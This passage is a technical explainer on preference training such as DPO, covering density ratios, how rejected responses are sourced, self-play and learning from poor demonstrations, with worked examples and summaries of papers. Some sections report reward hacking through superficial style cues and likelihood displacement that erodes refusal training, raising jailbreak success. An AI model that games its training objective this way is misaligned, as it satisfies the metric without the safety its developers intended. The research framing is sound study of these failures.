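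Ordinary comparisons aren't independent draws either, since the judge decides which of two particular trajectories wins. The density ratios for A, B and C are 3.95, 1.60 and 0.65, so on the log scale A is 1.81 above C and B is 0.91 above C. The true gaps are 2 and 1, so the error is modest here. DPO would learn exactly 1.81 and 0.91 if someone shuffled the losers so that each winner was paired with a loser from another comparison.

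If the rejected items come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the leading $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the $p_-$ in the denominator. This leaves $p_+$, so DPO just imitates the preferred data. The three training sets in the table below have the same preferred items but different rejected ones. Training uses $\beta = 1$ and the sampling policy as reference in each case.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average return |
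|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy, before training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| DPO, winners paired with fresh draws from the reference policy | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| DPO, winners paired with losers from other pairs | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| DPO, original pairs | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Maximum-entropy expert | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

The losing trajectories account for more than half of the improvement over the sampling policy. Replacing them with new samples discards the information that C loses far more often than it wins.

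Pan and colleagues also write the theorem as an objective. The optimal DPO policy minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_+) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_-) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

An imitation learner would have only the first term. DPO also moves away from the rejected data and stays near the reference policy, and the last two terms cancel in exactly the case where DPO reduces to imitation. Put differently, DPO acts as though the reward were $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A trajectory can be the most common item in the preferred data, as C is, and still get the lowest reward because it is even more common in the rejected data. The learned reward therefore depends on where the rejected items came from as much as on the preferred ones. (In Pan and colleagues' experiments on language models, though, improving the chosen responses helped much more than changing the rejected ones.)

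The penalty weight $\beta$ also has a large effect. Pan and colleagues report that developers often set it between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the density ratio to a power between 10 and about 33. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the pairs in the table's second row, which give plain imitation at $\beta = 1$, produce about 0.81 A, 0.18 B and almost no C. The policy moves from the reference policy towards the preferred data and goes well past it.

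There is one common set-up in which a small $\beta$ has the opposite effect. Some developers keep the preferred responses fixed, perhaps written by people or by a stronger model, and have the model in training write new rejected responses as it goes. Pan and colleagues prove that for small $\beta$ the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference policy. The density-ratio formula shows why. Once the current policy is itself the source of the rejected items, $p_- = \pi$, and training can come to rest only where

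$$\pi(\tau) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\; p_+(\tau)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.15 A, 0.36 B and 0.48 C, nearly matching the distribution of the preferred responses. Once the policy produces A as often as it appears in the preferred data, A is no longer over-represented among the preferred responses and gets no further reward. In this set-up the algorithm treats preferred data as expert data, and the resulting policy is only as good as the preferred responses.

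### Methods that estimate a ratio directly

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe preference training as the estimation of a ratio, but they don't all mean the same ratio. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, work with the odds within a pair. They show that the best DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

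and that DPO estimates the last fraction by logistic regression. Other standard estimators could replace the logistic one without changing the optimum. *BSO* (2026) builds on this reading for safety training. Here the fraction compares how often $a$ beats $b$ with how often $b$ beats $a$ when the two meet. For A and C it is 7.4, the judge's true odds. Dividing A's density ratio by C's gives 6.1 instead. The pairwise version doesn't need independent draws, and it makes no claim that the preferred data resemble an expert's.

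Methods that take single responses labelled good or bad do rely on the density ratio, because they have no pairs. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two of them, binary classifier optimisation (BCO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). BCO trains the reward to tell preferred from rejected responses, and with enough data the reward it learns is $\log(p_+/p_-)$ plus a constant. KTO uses a different loss on the same kind of data. The paper proves that the lowest possible loss is a fixed function of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions for BCO, and of the total variation distance between them for KTO. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and for the winners and losers among A, B and C it is 0.26.

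These distances measure how easily someone could tell the two piles apart, not how good the preferred pile is. Lowering every return in the example by 100 would leave every comparison, and so every distance, unchanged.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, go furthest in treating preferred data as the goal. They define alignment as matching the distribution of preferred responses, and they prove that their method (DDRO) converges to that distribution as the data grow, without any model of how people choose. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture,

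$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p_+ + (1-t)\,p_-,$$

where $t$ is the share of responses that labellers prefer. An estimate of $p_-/p_+$ then gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}/p_+$, and from that $p_+$ itself. The assumption holds exactly for the A, B, C pairs, with $t = \tfrac12$, so DDRO would converge to 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47. More data would bring it closer to those figures and no closer to an expert. In practice Higuchi and Suzuki add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, to prevent the model from forgetting what it knew, and this would leave it closer still to its starting point.

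DDRO makes more sense when the labels are absolute. If $t$ is the fraction of responses labelled good, $p_+$ can't exceed $\pi_{\text{ref}}/t$, and the twofold limit on pairwise winners is the case $t = \tfrac12$. If strict labellers approve only one response in twenty, an excellent response can be up to twenty times as common in the preferred data as in the model's ordinary output. Whether the preferred data are expert-like then depends on the labellers' standard for "good". But such strictness can make DDRO's training unstable. As *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) points out, $p_-/p_+$ can grow without limit where one distribution contains responses that the other lacks. The paper substitutes a relative ratio that stays finite.

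Xiao and colleagues turned their own argument into an algorithm too, direct imitation learning (DIL). It sets out to match $p_+$ by using $\log(p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Estimating that ratio requires samples from the reference policy, and Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses for this, because they want to make those responses less likely and found that it worked well. For each pair, the default loss is

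$$-\frac{\pi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} + \frac12\left(\frac{\pi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)^2.$$

With that substitution, DIL no longer imitates the chosen responses. On the A, B, C data, the policy with the lowest loss gives A probability 0.34, B 0.39 and C 0.27. This is close to the RLHF policy and far from the distribution of chosen responses that DIL was meant to imitate.

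The experiments support the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference policy, so training began from a model that already imitated the preferred data. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO-trained model beat the reference model in 71% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 69% on dialogues, and the DIL-trained model did so in 75% and 73%. Against the chosen responses, DPO won 58% and 59% of the time, and DIL 60% and 65%. A model that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would win about half the time. Part of the margin may come from GPT-4's biases as a judge, but the models were clearly doing something other than copying.

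Their training curves are more direct evidence, since they don't depend on a judge. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, the probability of the chosen responses fell during training. The gap between chosen and rejected responses still widened because the probability of the rejected responses fell faster, and the DPO loss depends only on that gap. Of the methods they compared, DIL reduced the probability of the chosen responses least. An algorithm that treated those responses as expert behaviour would have raised their probability.

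## How are rejected trajectories chosen, and what does the choice teach the reward?

When preferred and rejected trajectories come from separate sources, DPO scores a trajectory by how much more common it is in the preferred source than in the rejected one. Even excellent preferred trajectories can therefore teach a strange reward if the rejected ones are badly matched to them. Developers usually produce the rejected half of a pair in one of four ways:

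- They sample twice from one model and reject the loser. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give the safety data set BeaverTails as an example: a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt.
- They take the output of a weaker model. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs data set, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and LLaMA-13B wrote every rejected one.
- They set the current policy's own output against an expert's. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced this method for language models under the name SPIN. It prefers a human's response to one from the model's previous version.
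- They damage a good trajectory on purpose. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, flip plus and minus signs in an expert's solution to a maths problem. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces a segment of a response with text from the model.

When one model writes both answers, a judge has to compare them to decide which is better. If the pair instead comes from a strong and a weak model or an expert and a learner, or consists of a solution and a damaged copy of it, the label usually just records where each answer came from, so the assumption that preferred answers are expert behaviour is built into the data.

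### A reward that recognises the source

Suppose a question has three possible responses: a plain correct answer, the same answer with headings and emojis, and a wrong answer. An expert, perhaps a stronger model, gives them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The model being trained gives them 40%, 5% and 55% of the time, and its responses serve as the rejected data.

| Response | Expert (preferred) | Model in training (rejected) | Density ratio | Learned reward (log of the ratio) |
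|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Decorated, correct | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | −1.70 |

The decorated answer gets the highest reward, although the expert gives the plain answer more often. Decoration adds 1.86 to the reward and correctness adds 1.93, so a response gains almost as much from looking like the expert's as from being right.

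The effect on the trained policy depends on the penalty weight $\beta$. With the model in training as the reference policy, DPO reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly at $\beta = 1$. At lower values, the policy uses the expert's style more often than the expert does. It gives the decorated answer 83% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and practically every time at $\beta = 0.1$, which is within the range developers often use.

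A judge who compares two samples from the same model avoids this. Dividing the earlier formula for the distribution of winners by the one for losers gives a density ratio of

$$\frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)} = \frac{w(\tau)}{1-w(\tau)}.$$

where $w$ is the win rate. The sampling probability cancels. If a Bradley–Terry judge finds the two correct answers equally good, and both better than the wrong one by one unit of return, the correct answers each get a ratio of 1.68 and the wrong one gets 0.66. Decoration earns nothing, however rare it is in the model's output. (A judge who likes emojis would still reward them.)

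Labelling by source can also reward mistakes. On an easy question, the model might give the plain correct answer 93% of the time, the decorated one 5% and the wrong one 2%, while the expert's frequencies stay the same. The ratios of expert to model frequency are then 0.54, 8 and 5, so the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the plain correct one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for self-play training in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They note that on a nontrivial subset of prompts, the expert's response may be no better than the model's, or partly worse, and the reward can overfit to these misleading comparisons.

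Huang and Goyal compared source labels with a reward model's labels on the same pairs, which makes the test fairly clean. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B separately on each set of labels and measured its length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 baseline on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions. The win rate was 14.2% before this training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, and 10.3% after training on the source labels. Training on pairs sampled from the model itself gave 22.8%.

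Their other results were less consistent. On another benchmark, source labels improved the same model, but three of the four data sets labelled by a reward model improved it more. With LLaMA-2-7B as the starting model, source labels came last on every measure but fell below the starting model on only three of the four measures. Huang and Goyal also found that the stronger model used more emojis and that the trained models' output reflected such differences in style.

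They propose scoring a pair by its reward margin (the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores) divided by a measure of how different the responses are. That measure adds the number of token edits between them to the difference in their log probabilities under the reference policy. The score correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. This fits the example above, where differences unrelated to correctness caused the trouble.

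### Safety training with someone else's answers

Style can do more harm in safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained them with DPO on pairs they built in different ways from the same 10,000 prompts. They used UltraFeedback prompts and five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning for general ability. They used SafeRLHF prompts for safety, and then tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. GPT-4o graded 100 responses per model, and an attack counted as successful if the response got the worst possible harm score.

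The recipe made almost no difference to general ability. For each model, the average benchmark score varied by no more than two percentage points between recipes. For safety the differences were large:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Attack success, mean of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the data set | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
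| A larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original pairs, human labels | Original pairs, human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The last row of the table supports this, but the difference between the first three rows and the other four is larger. In the first three, no judge compared the two responses in a pair, and attacks succeeded more than half the time. In the other four, a reward model or a person compared them, and the average rate was never above 28%. A good part of the harm therefore probably came from labelling responses by source, and a smaller part from mixing sources. With only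 100 responses per model, a single rate could easily be off by several points, but the gap between the two groups is much larger. A cruder measure based on keywords gave a less consistent ranking. For Llama-2-7B, it gave a rate of 66% for the model's own outputs and 42% for the pool of eleven models.

The training curves suggest that the problem was how easily the GPT-4o pairs could be told apart. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model itself wrote both responses, the loss started high and fell slowly. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered at 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on the model's own pairs.

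DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(r(\tau^-) - r(\tau^+))$, which is close to zero once the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one. If a superficial feature is enough to separate the two sources, the model can reach that point quickly and then learn little more about safety from the pair. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model satisfies the training objective without learning what its designers intended.

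They couldn't identify the feature, though. For pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Across all their models and data sets, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately separable, perhaps because nearly identical responses carry too weak a safety signal.

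### Rewards trained as discriminators

Some methods train a source detector on purpose. In adversarial imitation learning, a reward function learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner is trained to earn that reward. Li and colleagues write this as

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \psi(r),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert policy and $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the reward under control. They show that SPIN fits this form. The language model plays both roles, because its reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the model from the previous round. *SPACE* (2025), a later variant, trains the model openly as a classifier of human against synthetic responses.

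Each round of SPIN is a DPO problem in which the previous model is both the reference policy and the source of the rejected responses. The preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, so the density-ratio formula applies exactly. If every round reached its optimum, the policy would follow

$$\pi_{k+1}(\tau) \propto \pi_k(\tau)^{1-1/\beta}\; \pi^*(\tau)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ a single round reaches the expert. At $\beta = 2$ each round halves the remaining distance on the log scale. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy overshoots the expert by as much as it originally fell short. In the decorated-answer example, the first round gives 16% plain, 83% decorated and 0.5% wrong, and the second returns the policy to its initial 40%, 5% and 55%. Below 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the one before. In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum, so such large swings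 are unlikely, but stability is a concern in this literature.

Li and colleagues trace part of the instability to the lack of a limit on SPIN's reward. They penalise the squared reward on both expert and model responses, with weight $c$, which keeps the optimal reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. At $c = 1$, the three responses in the example would get rewards of 0.11, 0.78 and −0.69. The decorated answer still gets the highest reward, so the limit steadies training without changing which features earn a high reward. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing self-play methods in their fine-tuning experiments.

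In self-play, the density ratio also approaches 1 everywhere as the model's responses approach the expert's, so the reward becomes flat. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes this problem and adds a third response, from the model before self-play, as a fixed point of comparison. The target is still the expert data, and these methods are justified in treating preferred responses as expert behaviour only if an expert produced them.

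Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, used a discriminator as a reward model for image generators. They call the method GAN-RM, after generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator. It has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of target images that represent what people want. Liu and colleagues took 500 from JourneyDB, a public image collection.
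2. Train a classifier to tell the target images from the generator's output, then retrain it with some of the generator's highest- and lowest-scoring images added as extra examples.
3. Have the generator make ten images for each prompt, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.
4. Train the generator on these pairs with DPO, and repeat with a new classifier.

Both images in each step 3 pair come from the same generator, so they differ less than an expert's image and a learner's image would. The label still depends on resemblance to the target set.

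The results were good for so little data. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, GAN-RM beat DiffusionDPO, which was trained on a million human preference labels, on two of three automatic measures of human preference and tied with it on the third. Fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the trained model to the original 74.4% of the time. On the larger SDXL model, DiffusionDPO was ahead on all three measures. GAN-RM had a better FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images (lower is better). But Liu and colleagues computed the FID against JourneyDB, which also supplied the target images, so the FID favours a method that teaches resemblance to JourneyDB.

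In their safety experiment, Liu and colleagues used safe images as the target set. The score for inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the match between image and prompt also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591, and the FID worsened from 110 to 118. They describe image quality as preserved, which seems generous. A classifier that separates safe images from a generator's output can pick up any difference between the two sets, including some that may have little to do with safety. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor target images would make the reward model worse.

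A similar idea exists for control tasks. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, start from recorded trajectories and a fixed set of preferences between them. A reward fitted only to these can fail on a new agent whose behaviour looks nothing like the recordings. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target, and a reward learned this way could not rank the agent's attempts. They therefore add "virtual preferences", which always favour a recorded state and action over one from the agent in training:

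$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_{\text{recorded}}) - r(x_{\text{agent}})\big).$$

Nobody makes these comparisons; the formula assumes that the policy behind the recordings is better than any other, which is the strongest form of the expert assumption. With virtual preferences, the agent matched the return of the recorded data, as a good imitator would. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the probability that each virtual preference is labelled correctly, which improved performance when the recordings were imperfect. Their method did better than the recorded preferences alone on six of seven tasks.

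### Rejected items that look like the expert's

If preferred and rejected trajectories differ in style, one remedy is to include the same styles on both sides. Fanconi and colleagues did this for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They learned a reward from worked solutions by people or strong language models, without a program to check answers during training. They argue that treating every expert solution as positive and every solution from the model being trained as negative teaches the reward to recognise style.

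They therefore treat a model's solution as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and damaged copies of the expert's solutions. For school-level arithmetic, they flip operators, slightly change numbers, or swap the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and scientific questions, they have ChatGPT write plausible arguments for wrong answers.

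In the example with the decorated answer, this would put both of the model's correct responses on the positive side, so a response would no longer lose reward for being plain. The damaged copies would add decorated wrong answers to the negative side, so decoration alone would no longer earn a reward.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The simple split gave 31% accuracy. Moving solutions with matching answers to the positive side raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding damaged copies left accuracy between 56% and 58%, but the reward became better at picking the best of several solutions. Choosing by reward instead of at random improved accuracy by 8 percentage points without damaged copies and by 18 with all three types of damage. The correlation between reward and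 formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

Even with better data, the learned reward rose in some training runs while accuracy on held-out questions did not, most often when the reward scored every token. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 85.8% with one score at the end of the solution and 38.4% with a score on every token, compared with 70.1% from plain imitation of the expert solutions. Fanconi and colleagues add that a fall in the discriminator's accuracy to 50% usually indicates that the learner has caught up with the expert, but is meaningful only if the learner's answers have also improved.

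The method beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and task, using the best of three scoring schemes for each. This somewhat favours the method, because there was no similar selection for imitation.

They also tested whether the reward could be used to locate mistakes, by altering one step in a correct solution and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sharpest drop was within seven tokens of the altered step 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The alterations were of the same types as those used to train the reward, so the method may work less well on natural mistakes.

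### How much do rejected responses drive DPO?

Rejected responses can also have too much influence. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probability of the chosen response and that of the rejected one, and that shrinking the denominator is an easy way to raise a ratio. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities are

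$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(\tau^-)} = \frac{\beta s}{\pi(\tau^-)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(\tau^+)} = -\frac{\beta s}{\pi(\tau^+)},$$

where $s = \sigma(r(\tau^-) - r(\tau^+))$ is the factor that approaches zero once the model separates the pair.

In one of their illustrations, the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, so DPO's pull on the rejected response is four times as strong as its pull on the chosen one. When the rejected probability has fallen to 0.01, it is forty times as strong. From the starting values, raising the chosen probability to 1 would multiply the ratio by 2.5, while cutting the rejected probability to 0.001 would multiply it by 100. DPO could therefore reduce its loss even while the chosen response became less likely.

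These numbers are more realistic for one-word answers than for long ones. Measured in log probabilities, the two pulls are equal and opposite, and the imbalance arises because a probability of 0.4 has little room to rise. A response of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability, so it has plenty of room. Still, the pattern appears in real training. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected ones faster. Such heavy repetition exaggerates the effect, but Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with Mistral-7B, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test prompts too.

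When the preferred data is poor, it can be right for the probability of chosen responses to fall. In the earlier example with trajectories A, B and C, the worst trajectory, C, is the most common winner, and DPO at $\beta = 1$ rightly makes it much rarer. The policy improves even though the typical probability (the geometric mean) of a chosen trajectory falls from 35% to 32%, while that of a rejected one falls from 48% to 30%.

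Kim and colleagues' study of sampling quality in DPO gives the general rule that a training step makes a response more likely only if its true probability of winning exceeds the probability implied by the current model. At the start of training the model implies 50% for every trajectory, but C wins only 39% of the time, so the first step does not make C more likely.

That rule doesn't explain why a response can become less probable even though it wins every comparison it appears in, as a chosen response does when it appears only once in the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called the fall "likelihood displacement". They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" could fall from 0.85 to 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. In all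 their single-prompt runs, the probability of the preferred word fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point in training.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors a language model stores for each token, which are often similar for tokens with related meanings. A training step that favours "No" over "Never" pushes the model's internal state along the difference between their vectors. What the two words have in common, roughly their negative meaning, cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may happen to point towards "Yes". The more similar the preferred and rejected responses are in the model's internal representation, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose.

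Training on pairs that are too similar can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised term to keep the chosen responses likely. Pairs can therefore be too similar as well as too different, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that moderate separability worked best.

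Another drawback of the supervised term is that it makes DPO partly an imitation method again. Cho and colleagues calculate that, with common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the supervised term), imitation contributes at least ten times as much as the preference term to the pull on the chosen response. This makes sense if an expert wrote the chosen responses, but for the winners in the A, B, C example it would pull the policy back towards C.

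Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. With equal weights and a reference probability of 0.1, the mixture can't fall below 0.05, so once the current model's probability is close to zero, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. On a test of instruction-following, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so these gains are only suggestive.

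These findings are compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected responses matters much less than that of chosen ones, because DPO's gradient has no term for how bad a rejected response is. The gradient depends on how likely the response is under the current model and, through shared parameters, on how closely it resembles the chosen one. Two rejected responses of equal quality can therefore have very different effects. The evidence also doesn't support blaming the rejected side alone. In Wang and colleagues' three worst recipes, the rejected responses came from the model itself, as they did in the best one, and the preferred responses came from people or stronger models. Fanconi and colleagues' damaged copies, which changed only the negative side, barely affected the trained model's accuracy. The most important factor is probably whether the two sides differ mainly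 in the quality that the reward is supposed to measure.

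## Can a reward learned from poor trajectories lead to better behaviour than any of them?

A comparison between two poor trajectories still shows the direction of improvement. Suppose a robot makes three runs to the goal, crossing six, four and three squares of a rug, and a judge always prefers the run that crosses fewer squares. A learner that imitates the preferred runs will still cross the rug, but one that fits a reward to the comparisons will learn that each square lowers the reward. An agent trained on that reward will look for a route that avoids the rug entirely, even though none of the three runs did.

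The same three runs can also mislead, because they all reach the goal and comparing them can't show whether reaching it matters. A robot that never leaves the start also avoids the rug, so the learned reward may be as high for staying there as for walking around the rug.

### Ranked demonstrations in control tasks

Robotics researchers studied this question before it became one about language models. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), by Brown, Goo and colleagues, introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). The method uses a few demonstrations, possibly all poor, ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts it so that segments from better-ranked demonstrations get higher total reward, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as Christiano and colleagues. An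 agent then learns to maximise this reward. Nobody ranks the agent's new behaviour, so the reward has to be accurate for behaviour outside the original ranking.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots and on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained agent. The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In Q*bert the best demonstration scored 800 and the agent more than 32,000. In Hero the agent scored nothing. Imitation methods mostly did worse than the demonstrations they copied. But the demonstrations came from different stages of one agent's training, and Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score. An agent learning a game probably improves in a fairly consistent way, for example by surviving longer, and this makes the trend easier to extrapolate.

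A second method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first trained a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations. They then made it take random actions more and more often, and ranked its runs by assuming that those with more random actions were worse. The rest of the method followed T-REX. The resulting agents surpassed the demonstrator on most of the tasks.

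They also stated a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the true return of the best policy minus that of the demonstrations. On the right, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. An error of that size at every step adds up to at most $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ over a run, and it can count once against the best policy and once in favour of the learned one. The remaining term, $\epsilon_\Phi$, is the largest difference between the two policies' totals on any single feature.

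A poor demonstrator therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy, because there is more room for improvement. The condition is still strict, though. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward's error in every state, including those that no demonstration visited, must be less than a two-hundredth of the shortfall. Ranking poor runs correctly doesn't guarantee this. In the rug example, the learned reward ranks all three runs correctly but is still wrong about the goal.

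### Answers from weaker models

Language models offer a sharper test, because researchers can train the same model on the same poor answers in two ways, by imitation and by comparison. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They had two smaller Llama models answer the same prompts, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1 billion, and always counted the larger model's answer as preferred. Neither model was better than the student on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The results there were:

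| Training given to the 8B student | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 3B model's answers (the 3B model scores 75.7%) | 70.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 1B model's answers (the 1B model scores 44.4%) | 46.4% |
| DPO, 3B answers preferred to 1B answers | 81.5% |

The second and fourth rows use the same preferred answers. Treating them as expert behaviour lowered the student's score by nearly six points, while treating them as the better half of a pair raised it by more than five.

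An earlier experiment in the same paper gave a similar result with data that people use in practice. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO raised it to 64.5.

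These pairs are labelled by which model wrote each answer, a method that did badly in the tests by Huang and Goyal and by Wang and colleagues. One likely reason it did better here is that both answers come from models of one family, so they differ less in style than an answer from GPT-4o and one from a small open model. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs, it agreed with the labels based on model size 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave about the same average performance.

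They also compared their approach with Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for preference training. That recipe collects answers from 22 models, including GPT-4o and models with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o grade them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues trained the same student on the same prompts, but used answers from Qwen-2.5-3B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the rejected ones. The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 before training to 63.4 with the small models' answers and 63.0 with the Tülu 3 data. The Llama pair from the table reached 61.1.

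"Weaker than the student" is true only on average, however. Qwen-2.5-3B averages 57.5, slightly above the student, and scores 63.1 on MATH (competition problems), where the student scores 31.2. Training raised the student's MATH score to 42.6, a big improvement but still far below the model that supplied its preferred data. The Llama pair is a cleaner case. Its 3B model averages 55.5, and the student trained on the pair's answers scored higher than both that model and the untrained student on eight of the 11 benchmarks.

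#### How poor can the preferred answers be?

To find out what makes a preference pair useful, Geng and colleagues combined seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible pairings and trained a separate student on the preference pairs from each. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. Student performance rose with the average gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

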